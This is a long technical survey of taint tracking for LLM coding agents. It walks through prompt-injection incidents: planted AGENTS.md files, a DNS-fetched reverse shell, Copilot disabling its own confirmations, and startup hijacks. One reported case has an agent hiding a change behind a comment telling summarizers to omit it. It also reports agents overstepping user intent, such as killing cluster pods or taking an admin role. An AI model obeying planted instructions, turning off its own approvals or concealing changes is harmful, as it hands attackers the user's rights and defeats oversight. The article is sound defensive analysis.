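# Taint tracking through files and execution order in LLM agent tool use

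## How untrusted text becomes a command, and what taint tracking is

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that marks data as it enters a system, passes the mark on to anything a program makes from that data, and checks for the mark just before an action that could do damage. Programmers have used it since the 1980s to keep text supplied by strangers out of the commands their software runs. In the last few years, researchers have begun adapting it to LLM agents, which are large language models connected to tools that let them search the web, edit files and run programs.

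An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of it may come from a person who wants the agent to do something the user did not ask for. This text can go from a web page into a destructive command directly or through several steps. For example, the agent may save it in a notes file, copy it into a script, and run that script the next day under a harmless-looking name. Taint tracking marks untrusted text, but it helps only if the mark stays with the text through all of these steps and the tracking doesn't block so much ordinary work that people turn it off.

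### The agent loop

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which most agents work. Software around the model sends it the conversation so far. The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file". The software carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls. The text the model works from, including all those results, is called its context.

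Three tools matter here: one reads a file, one writes a file, and one runs a command in the shell (the program that takes typed instructions and starts other programs). The shell tool can do by far the most. Kim and colleagues point out that a command can load scripts and launch further programs, so a single tool call may perform many file and network operations. The command may run in a rented cloud machine, in a sealed-off container, or on the user's own computer. On the user's computer, it has the user's rights unless someone has restricted it. It can then open any file the user can, including any that hold passwords and keys, because the operating system applies the same permissions to a command the model chose as to one the user typed.

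Files also remain after the agent's loop ends, so a later session can read or run a file with nothing in its context to show where the contents came from.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads during a task, which the model then follows as if the user had given them. The attacker might use a web page or an email and the user is innocent, whereas in a *direct* prompt injection the attacker is the person typing. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023, treats this as a mismatch of authority, because text from an outside source directs the agent even though that source has no right to. Since the agent acts for the user, the attacker gains the user's permissions.

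A model may follow instructions in an email partly because of how the text reaches it. The user's request, the web page and the contents of a file all arrive as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and pass through the same layers. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this as the lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers try to teach models which instructions take priority, but models may not follow that ranking. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this lack of separation with traditional software, which keeps code and data apart, and gives the example of an email telling the agent to ignore the user and forward confidential messages to the attacker.

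Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who can supply some of the data that tools return and observe some effects of the agent's actions, but cannot alter the agent's configuration or tamper with the model's queries and answers. If the agent requests a page from the attacker's server, the attacker sees the exact address requested, so the request alone leaks any password included in the address. Several documented attacks fit this description.

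A page can also contain an injected instruction that the model ignores. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of injected text from its control over the model, since a detector trained to spot the text may reveal nothing about whether the model follows it. Taint tracking checks for neither. It marks a page based on where the page came from, so an attacker can't avoid the mark by changing the wording, but harmless pages get the same mark.

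### Sources, sinks, labels and the join

A *source* is a place where marked data enters, a *sink* is an action with security consequences, and the mark is called *taint*. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, splits any taint policy into three rules: how taint enters, how it spreads as instructions execute, and where to check for it. Its example is a three-line program that reads a number from outside and doubles it, adds 5, and jumps to the instruction at the resulting address. With an input of 20, the address is 45. Because the input is tainted, the doubled number is too, and so is the sum, since one tainted operand is enough. The machine halts instead of jumping to 45 because an outsider chose that address, even though nothing else is wrong with it.

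The standard worry for ordinary web applications is a form field that flows into a database query, but agents need a different list of inputs and sinks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, lists earlier memory entries, descriptions of add-on skills and workspace files among the inputs to follow, and shell executors, URL fetchers and memory writers among the sinks. Memory is both an input and a sink because an agent can later read what it wrote there.

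A *label* is the recorded security status of a piece of data. The smallest useful system has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and one rule for combining them, called the *join*. Under this rule, data made from several inputs carries the restrictions of all of them. The join is usually written ⊔, with trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted and every other combination untrusted. Suppose a user keeps their own notes in `notes.txt`, and the policy allows only trusted code to run.

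| Step | Labels going in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a forum post as `post.txt` | untrusted | `post.txt` is untrusted |
| A command merges `notes.txt` and `post.txt` into `setup.sh` | trusted, untrusted | `setup.sh` is untrusted |
| Another command copies `setup.sh` to `build.sh` | untrusted | `build.sh` is untrusted |
| In a new session, the agent tries to run `build.sh` | untrusted | the check fails and the code does not run |

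`build.sh` is labeled untrusted even though the user may have written half of it, because the other half is enough to do harm. In the last row, the file name doesn't indicate whether the file can be trusted, so the decision depends entirely on a label stored in the previous session.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives the general theory. It defines a set of security classes, called labels here, and a relation stating which class may flow into which. The join of two classes is their least upper bound, the least restrictive class into which both may flow. If a program computes a value from inputs a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the join of the inputs' classes must be allowed to flow into the class of b. If b's class is fixed, the system must refuse any write that breaks this rule. If the class changes with b's contents, as it does for the files in the table, the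 system must raise it so that the flow is allowed.

Denning also showed that if every single operation is secure in this sense, then so is any sequence of operations. Ordinary permission checks don't give this guarantee, because each one covers only whether the agent may open a particular file or contact a particular host, and nothing carries over to the next check. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a theft that passes authorisation at every step: the agent reads a credential, packs it into an archive, and uploads the archive to a host on the approved list. Under Denning's check, the credential's secrecy label carries over to the archive, and the upload fails if the host has no right to the credential.

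*Provenance* is a record of which sources and steps produced a file, a message or an action, and it is more detailed than a label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents provenance as a graph that connects documents, tool outputs and memory items to the steps that used them. One can work out a label from such a graph, but not the reverse, because "untrusted" does not identify which page the untrusted text came from.

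### Integrity and confidentiality

The table above concerns *integrity*, which is whether untrusted data may influence an action. *Confidentiality* is who may receive data. A forum post is public and untrusted, while a file of passwords is secret and trustworthy, so a label usually has one part for integrity and another for confidentiality. *Information-flow control*, the enforcement of rules on where labelled data may go, usually has a policy for each.

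Kim and colleagues define an integrity policy and a confidentiality policy for agents. The integrity policy permits an action only if the model's decision depends only on trusted inputs, so the context and the relevant arguments of the tool call must be labelled trusted. The confidentiality policy permits sending data only if every recipient is authorised to read it. When data from different sources is combined, the join of their reader labels is the intersection of the sets of authorised readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

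A system can also require that an action satisfy at least one of the two policies. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a private contract to a new client. The email violates the confidentiality policy because the client is not yet on the list of readers. The system still allows it if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context, because the request can then only have come from the user's side. If the agent had already read a stranger's web page, the email would violate both policies and the system would block it.

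### Copying and influence

Taint is simple to track when data moves by copying, which Denning called *explicit* flow. Denning also gave an example of *implicit* flow. Suppose b starts at a nonzero value and the program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who then looks at b knows whether a was zero, even though nothing was copied from a to b. The leak happens even when the condition is false and the program leaves b unchanged.

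For agents, the implicit kind is most of the problem. For example, a web page might recommend clearing out old backups, and a model might then compose a delete command that contains no words from the page. A tracker that looks for copied text would find nothing, even though the page caused the command. Wang and colleagues add that influence is not the same as support, because a false memory item can cause an action while giving no good reason for it.

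Denning's paper describes an earlier answer, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that keeps a label on the program's current position. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, the label rises to include that secret, and everything written inside the branch inherits the label. The label drops back when the program leaves the branch. Agent systems do something similar with a *context label*, the combined label of everything now in the model's working text, and apply it to whatever the model does next. Unlike the machine's label, the context label ordinarily stays up, because a web page the model has read remains in the context. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) instead tries to track influence through the model itself.

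### Reading a command or watching it run

*Static inspection* examines the text of a command or script before it runs. *Dynamic tracking* monitors what the command reads, writes and sends while it runs. For ordinary programs, according to Ming's dissertation, static taint analysis covers all possible paths without running anything but loses some accuracy, while dynamic analysis is more accurate but often too slow to be practical.

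Shell commands weaken the case for static inspection. What `make test` does depends on a file called `Makefile`, on the programs that file names, and on any changes earlier commands made to them. The safety of a step therefore depends on the *run order*, the sequence in which commands and file changes happen. *Tether* (2026) calls this problem "ambiguous tool semantics" and notes that earlier agent monitors assumed structured calls with explicit targets, such as sending an email to a stated address, which shell commands don't provide. Kim and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably predict a command's effects in advance. Static inspection still has the advantage of happening before any damage, so dynamic tracking needs another way to stop damage before it happens.

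Dynamic tracking is feasible because programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach the disk or the network. Each request to the kernel, such as to open a file or connect to another machine, is a *system call*. A monitor that tracks system calls can detect every file a command opens, whether the program is a Python script or a compiled tool. But it cannot observe what happens inside the program. If a process reads file A and then writes file B, the monitor cannot determine whether anything from A ended up in B, so the safe course is to assume that something did.

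On Linux, a common way to build such a monitor is eBPF, which lets small programs be loaded into a running kernel, after a safety check, and attached to chosen events such as the opening of a file. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, uses eBPF to keep one table of tainted processes and another of tainted files. A monitored process becomes tainted when it opens a tainted file for reading, and a file becomes tainted when a tainted process opens it for writing. New processes inherit the taint of the process that started them. The file table identifies each file by its inode, the file system's internal record of the file, which stays the same when the file is renamed.

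Monitoring alone can't undo a harmful write, so a *staging layer* holds a command's changes until the monitor has checked them. The command reads the real files through this temporary layer, but its changes are saved in the layer and the originals stay the same. (This is called copy-on-write, and OverlayFS is a Linux version.) When the command finishes, the monitor checks the changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. Both Kim and colleagues and *Tether* use this technique. Staging can't undo network traffic, because no one can recall a message once a server has received it. Kim and colleagues therefore route all traffic through a proxy, which checks each request before forwarding it.

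### Over-tainting

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish two errors a tracker can make. Overtainting is marking a value that doesn't derive from a taint source, and undertainting is missing a real flow from one. Undertainting lets attacks through. In the broader sense that matters for agents, *over-tainting* means marking so much data that the system blocks harmless actions or asks the user to approve them.

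System-call monitors treat every file a process reads as affecting every file it writes. Context labeling treats every page as affecting every later decision. In Argus, taint lasts for the whole session and tool output flows back to the agent, so after one sensitive read, the agent and every command it later starts are tainted. Each of these assumptions is defensible and closes off a way for an attacker to hide, but together they can leave an agent needing permission for nearly everything an hour into its work.

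Every practical system needs a way to remove marks. This is called *declassification* for secrecy marks and *endorsement* for integrity marks. Someone must have the authority to do it, and removing a mark by mistake defeats the rest of the tracking. In many agent designs, the user has this authority, through an approval prompt.

### Taint tracking before language models

Most of these difficulties arose long before agents existed. By 1989, the programming language Perl had a form of taint checking for programs that run with more privileges than the person using them. Its manual says that outside data may not affect anything else outside the program, "at least, not by accident". Perl marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted, and blocks the use of tainted data in commands that start a shell or modify files. To remove the mark, a programmer normally has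 to extract the wanted part of the text with a pattern, but Perl does not check whether the pattern makes the data safe. Perl also does not mark a result as tainted if tainted data only determined which of two fixed strings to use.

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) extended the idea from one program to a whole Linux system, with two integrity levels. System files are high, while downloads and network-facing programs are low. A high process that reads a low file permanently drops to low and can no longer modify high files. Fraser conceded that LOMAC cannot distinguish a program that has read bad data and still works properly from one that the data has taken over, so it demotes both. Early versions also had a timing flaw: after LOMAC checked a file name, the kernel fetched the name again, and a program could change it in between. The fix was to copy the name once and use that copy for both the check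 and the action.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes an operating system whose kernel labels every object. Its running example is a virus scanner, which must read all of a user's files but should not send them to anyone. On Linux, a hijacked scanner could leak data in many ways, for instance by leaving it in a temporary file for the scanner's update program to pick up and send. HiStar taints the scanner and lets only a 110-line wrapper program release its result, so the user has to trust those 110 lines rather than the more than 40,000 in the scanner. Some leaks remain possible. For example, a program can signal to another by varying how heavily it uses the processor.

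Krohn, Yip and colleagues brought similar controls to ordinary Linux and OpenBSD with Flume, a system described in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (2007). Flume keeps separate secrecy and integrity labels on each process and file. Secrecy labels stop a text editor that Bob has downloaded from posting his private files to a public site. Integrity labels ensure that when Charlie edits a critical start-up file, the editor and every library it loads come from a certified source. The researchers moved an existing 91,000-line wiki onto Flume by changing about a thousand lines. The wiki then ran 43% slower when serving pages and 34% slower when saving them.

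The best-known measurement from this period is *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010), which modified Android to follow data such as location and phone numbers through variables, messages between apps and files, as far as the network. In tests of 30 popular apps, it correctly flagged 105 transmissions of marked data. Enck and colleagues judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, and the other 68 came from 20 of the apps. TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14%, though the later journal version of the paper gives 32%. It does not follow implicit flows, so an app could use them to escape tracking. Enck and colleagues suggested that an app that did this would reveal its malice. That reasoning does not carry over to LLM agents, because a model produces an implicit flow whenever it reads a page and then decides what to do, even if nobody means harm.

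## Public incidents in which planted files led agents towards running code

Security researchers have published several cases in which a coding agent ran an attacker's code, or nearly did, because of a file in its working folder. The four below differ in the type of file and in how much the model contributed to the outcome. Only one happened on a real customer's computer, where the code never ran. The other three are demonstrations, so they show that an attack works but not how often attackers try it.

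### Instruction files and configuration files

An instruction file is text for the model to read, and the best-known format is `AGENTS.md`. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) describes it as a way to tell a coding agent where the relevant code is, which commands to run, and what must be true before a change is complete. The format is ordinary Markdown with no required sections, so a planted file can look just like a real one.

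A configuration file sets options for the software around the model, such as which helper programs to start and which actions need the user's approval. A taint tracker can account for an instruction file with a context label, because the file enters the model's context. It has to treat a configuration file differently, because that file can change what the agent does without the model ever reading it.

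Agents look for instruction files in the folder where the user starts them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads `AGENTS.md` before it does any work. Anthropic's Claude Code reads a similar file called `CLAUDE.md`. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` since September 2026 if there is no `CLAUDE.md`.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

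Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, starts with an alert from a customer's computer. A coding agent working in the Downloads folder was about to install a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any code ran. Forever researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet then traced the request to an `AGENTS.md` file in the same folder.

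The file was 13 KB long and looked like routine engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented installing the package as a way to set up tools before the user's task. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that the length and dull tone helped, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package.

Weizman and Samet ran the original file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex first edited its own settings to add a tool server, a helper program that Codex starts when it launches, and starting that server installed the package. Because these settings apply to the whole computer, the attacker's command would run again in every later Codex session, whatever folder the user opened. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers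 ran the real package only once.

For Claude Code, they wrote their own file, with instructions to send the agent's traffic through their server, disguised as a company gateway. Markovic reports that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses changes that look wrong. The attack still worked about half the time, but accounts differ on what counted as success. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, counts a leaked login token, while *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives the same figure for running code.

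Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with that name to Downloads without a click. According to David's summary of tests by BleepingComputer journalists, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file from the demonstration page and only displayed a notification, while Brave prompted the user first. David adds that this doesn't establish that the attacker used this route. Forever's subtitle, which describes attackers dropping such files "From the Web", therefore claims more than its evidence supports.

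Operating systems already block downloaded programs until the user approves them. This amounts to a simple taint check, with the download as the source and the program's launch as the sink. It didn't help here because `AGENTS.md` is plain text, and the operating system doesn't treat opening a text file as dangerous. Codex also follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and that trust extends to files that arrive later.

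Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the `AGENTS.md` in its folder is working as designed. Neither company commented on the research, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, and both advise starting agents from a project's own folder.

Forever also claims that this exposure is common. It says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, and that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there. Elsewhere in the same post, however, the "half" refers to companies whose employees use coding agents, with no mention of the folder. In both versions the figure is a share of companies, so a single employee might be enough for a company to be included. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in the claim, and KIberblick points out that nobody independent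 has checked Forever's numbers.

A planted instruction file can come from a code library as well as from the web. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) gave Codex a small project that used a malicious library. When the library ran, it wrote a new `AGENTS.md`, which Codex followed. The user had asked for a different greeting in the program. Codex added a five-minute delay instead, with a comment asking AI summarizers not to mention it, and the summary of the change left it out. Text from the library still influenced the model that wrote the summary after passing through an instruction file, a model and a source file.

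OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that this didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called that a fair assessment, because the attacker's library could already run code. In the test, the file appears while the project is running, so a taint tracker that monitors which process writes which file could mark it as tainted when it is created.

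### A repository with no visible payload

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates an attack on Claude Code that begins with an ordinary request from a developer. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept from Mozilla's 0DIN team, which rewards people who find flaws in AI systems.

The user asks Claude Code to get a repository running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the dependencies and runs the program, which stops with an error message that names a missing setup step. Claude Code runs that step, which the notes also recommend, and this starts a script that looks up a DNS text record and runs its contents as a command. In the demonstration, the command opened a reverse shell, which let the attacker run commands on the developer's computer with the developer's rights.

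Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The final command is missing from the repository, and the attacker can replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. But the script contains the step that runs whatever the lookup returns, and a reviewer could object to that without knowing what the record holds. They give no success rate or number of attempts, and 0DIN markets a security scanner. Their post mentions no response from Anthropic.

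This case is hard for an integrity policy to handle because the user asked the agent to run a stranger's project, and it did. A person who followed the same notes would have opened the same connection. A rule against running untrusted code would block the attack, but also the user's task.

A more useful rule would distinguish the repository, which the user chose, from the DNS record, which the user knew nothing about. The tracker would need to record each source's provenance, because the label "untrusted" applies equally to both. It would also need to follow data inside a running script, because the harmful text isn't on the computer until the script fetches it.

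Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch. Fetched content is hard to show in advance because the attacker can change the record between the check and the run, much as a program could change a file name under early versions of LOMAC.

### A settings file that controlled the confirmations

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside editors such as Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that its agent mode could create and change project files without asking, and that it wrote edits straight to disk instead of showing them for review first. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains how this led to running code.

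Copilot could edit the project's editor settings file, which had an experimental option that turned off every confirmation, including the ones for shell commands. An attacker could plant an instruction in a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue. When Copilot read it, Copilot would change the setting, which took effect immediately, and then run the attacker's command without asking for confirmation. Rehberger demonstrated this by making a calculator open on Windows and macOS. Hiding the instruction in invisible characters also worked, but unreliably, and models often refused it.

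Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and learned some weeks later that Microsoft was already tracking it. Microsoft's advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), followed on August 12 as CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft rated the severity at 7.8 out of 10, noted that a user has to trigger the attack, and recorded no exploitation. It credited Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with finding the flaw. The advisory covers Visual Studio 2022, with a fix in version 17.14.12, but Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code, a separate product. Rehberger writes that the August updates fixed the problem.

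Coding agents routinely edit project settings and run commands. This attack depends on the order of these two steps, because the command skips approval only if the edit comes first. A policy can therefore stop the attack at the edit by treating the settings file as a sink, so that Copilot can't write to it once untrusted text has entered the context.

It is hard to know which files to protect. Rehberger found other files that can be used to similar effect, including those that define editor tasks and tool servers. Developers often use several agents in one project, and one agent may be able to edit the file that determines what another can do. The list of protected files would have to cover every tool that reads its settings from the project folder.

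GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin later tested Copilot Chat and found that attacks reliably worked on even the most resistant model. User confirmations help only if the agent can't switch them off. The Stack reported Stepankin's conclusion that they are still necessary for now.

### Programs that start before the first prompt

The model made at least one bad choice in the Downloads and Copilot cases, and an unlucky one in the 0DIN case. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 3, 2026) describes attacks that need no choice by the model. They run after the user agrees to trust a folder but before the user types anything.

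An obvious way to run code from a planted file is with a *hook*, a command that an agent runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Codex now asks the user to review each project hook separately and skips it until the user approves. Datadog researchers found a way around this review through the project's tool servers. A Codex project can define servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. If the definition names a program on the user's own computer, Codex starts that program when the project opens, even if the model never uses the server's tools.

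Claude Code runs Git, the program that keeps a project's history, at startup to collect information about the repository. The project's settings can change the list of folders in which the system looks for programs, so the researchers put their own program named `git` in the repository and placed its folder first in the list. Claude Code ran their program, which executed their code and then called the real Git, so startup continued normally.

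Most defenses that monitor the model don't help here, because the context contains no attacker's text, so its label is clean, and the model has made no tool call to inspect. The operating system can still detect that a program is starting from, or because of, a file that a stranger wrote. A check at this point would need only a label on that file, as long as the check also covers the agent's own startup.

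Datadog Security Labs notes that even the hook review is incomplete, because the user approves the hook's exact definition but not the contents of any script it points to.

Datadog tested both routes itself and doesn't report an attacker using either, but it cites related attacks in the wild. In one campaign, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks defined in them. In another, three npm packages installed startup hooks in Claude Code. Datadog too has a commercial interest in the subject, since it is previewing a product that blocks attacks on coding agents.

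Its post describes no fix for the two new routes and no reply from either vendor. It notes only that both products tell developers to open repositories they trust. Anthropic had dealt with similar flaws before. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that hooks, MCP servers and environment settings in a repository could run commands and steal a user's Anthropic access keys. Check Point, the researchers' company, reported the problems and then worked with Anthropic's security team.

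### What the four chains share

| Case | Source | File that carried the content | Trigger | Step that looked ordinary | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | Unknown, possibly a web page | `AGENTS.md` | An agent starts work in the folder | Following project guidelines | Installing a package |
| 0DIN's repository | A stranger's repository and a DNS record | Setup notes and a script | The program reports an error | Running the documented fix | Running the fetched text |
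| Copilot | A source file, web page or issue | The file with the instruction, then the settings file | Copilot reads the instruction | Editing project settings | Changing confirmations, then running a command |
| Trusted repository | A stranger's repository | Project configuration | The user trusts and opens the folder | Starting a tool server or Git | Starting the attacker's program |

In each chain, the agent or the software around it gave a file authority because of where the file was. They treated a file with the right name in the right folder as the user's own guidelines or settings, whoever wrote it. A single decision to trust a folder therefore endorses every file inside, removing the taint mark even from files the user has never opened and, in the Downloads case, possibly from one that arrived later.

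None of the attackers needed the agent to exceed the user's permissions, and permission checks don't record who decided on an action. This is one reason reviewers who look at a single step can miss the chain from planted file to running code.

The attacker's file can also be on the disk before the agent starts, as it was in the Downloads and trusted-repository cases. A tracker that starts with the agent's session has no history for such a file, so it has to use a default label. If the default is "trusted", the tracker misses both attacks. If it is "untrusted", the user's own projects are also labeled that way, and the agent needs approval to run their tests. The solution is to label files when they arrive, which involves the browser and Git as well as the agent.

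## Command approval and command filters, and what checking one command at a time misses

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex mostly protect the user by checking each action shortly before it happens. The check may come from a person, a list of patterns or a second model. A sandbox, which the operating system enforces around a running program, limits what a command can reach if nobody checks it. Current products combine these methods, which work best when a single command is plainly harmful. But in most of the incidents above, an earlier step had already put a harmful file in place.

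### Human approval

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of these prompts and pay less attention as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

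Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, described below, approves about 99% of the actions it considers. To measure how carefully people check commands, someone has to plant a dangerous one and count how many people refuse it.

Anthropic tested command approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

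The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

### Pattern lists

Users can write rules to reduce the number of prompts. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test *)` covers any shell command that starts with `npm test`. Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and the first match decides. It splits a chained command and checks every part. The code editor Zed does the same, according to its *Tool permissions*. Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without a prompt.

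These rules match the text of a command. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for blocking that kind of access. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents and found the same general pattern, with access checks in individual tools rather than around the whole process.

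Many users also write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow every command and another 43% allow anything that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

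### Review by a second model

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in *auto mode* unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. As Anthropic first described it, reading a file needs no review, and neither does editing one inside the project, because the user can examine those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends allow rules that would let arbitrary code skip the review.

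The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about what the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

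The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic acknowledges that this also removes evidence of provenance, so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. The classifier can connect some steps, such as when the agent writes a script and then runs it, because both tool calls are in its input. But if the script came with a downloaded repository, the input doesn't include its contents.

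OpenAI's Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. On synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, though the second figure falls to 90.2% if destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers misled it into approving commands.

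Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude Code ran with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the effect of extra checks. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole difference.

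### Fixed sandboxes

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes what Codex can do from when it must ask for approval. On a user's computer, the default sandbox lets commands write only to the current workspace and temporary folders, and gives them no network access. Codex's settings folder and Git's records inside the workspace are read-only, which guards against an agent granting itself permissions the way Copilot did. Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits on writing. Anthropic says that the first time a command needs a new network domain, Claude Code prompts the user or, in auto mode, sends the command to the classifier.

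The operating system applies these limits to every program that a command starts, so a script can't gain access by running several steps below the command the user saw, which is an advantage over pattern lists. But the limits don't depend on what has happened earlier. Kim and colleagues give the example of fetching a public web address, which is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential information. A fixed list has to either permit the site, which is insecure, or block it, which interferes with ordinary work.

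A command can also set up later harm without leaving the sandbox. OpenAI states that actions inside the boundary continue without extra review, so a file written there may not have been checked before a later command uses it.

### What checks before execution do well

A check before execution can stop a command before it does any damage, and it takes little computation. Comparing a command with a list takes almost no time, and the first stage of Anthropic's classifier produces a single token.

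A reviewer can recognize many dangerous actions from the command and the user's request, without knowing the history of any file. Anthropic describes three that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, the user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

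Deny rules also give the same result for the same command text every time, and an injected instruction can't override them, because Claude Code enforces its rules outside the model.

### What the text of a command leaves open

Anthropic's documentation shows a sample prompt for approving `npm test`, with the description "Run the test suite". Like `make test`, this runs whatever the project's files specify, so the user can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

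The effects of a command can also change after the user approves it. The prompt offers to stop asking about `npm test`, and if the user accepts, Claude Code saves a rule for all later sessions in that repository. The user accepted with that day's behavior in mind. By the next run, a colleague or the agent may have edited the files it uses, but the command still matches the rule.

Writing a program and running it are separate actions too, and a checker that considers each one alone could reasonably approve both.

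### The same upload twice

*Tether* has an example that reduces the problem to three commands. An agent may read `data/servers.csv`, a company's confidential inventory, for local checks. It may also send harmless status reports to `api.github.com`, but it must never send the inventory there. The agent then does the following:

1. It uploads `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com`.
2. It copies `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt`.
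3. It uploads `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com` again.

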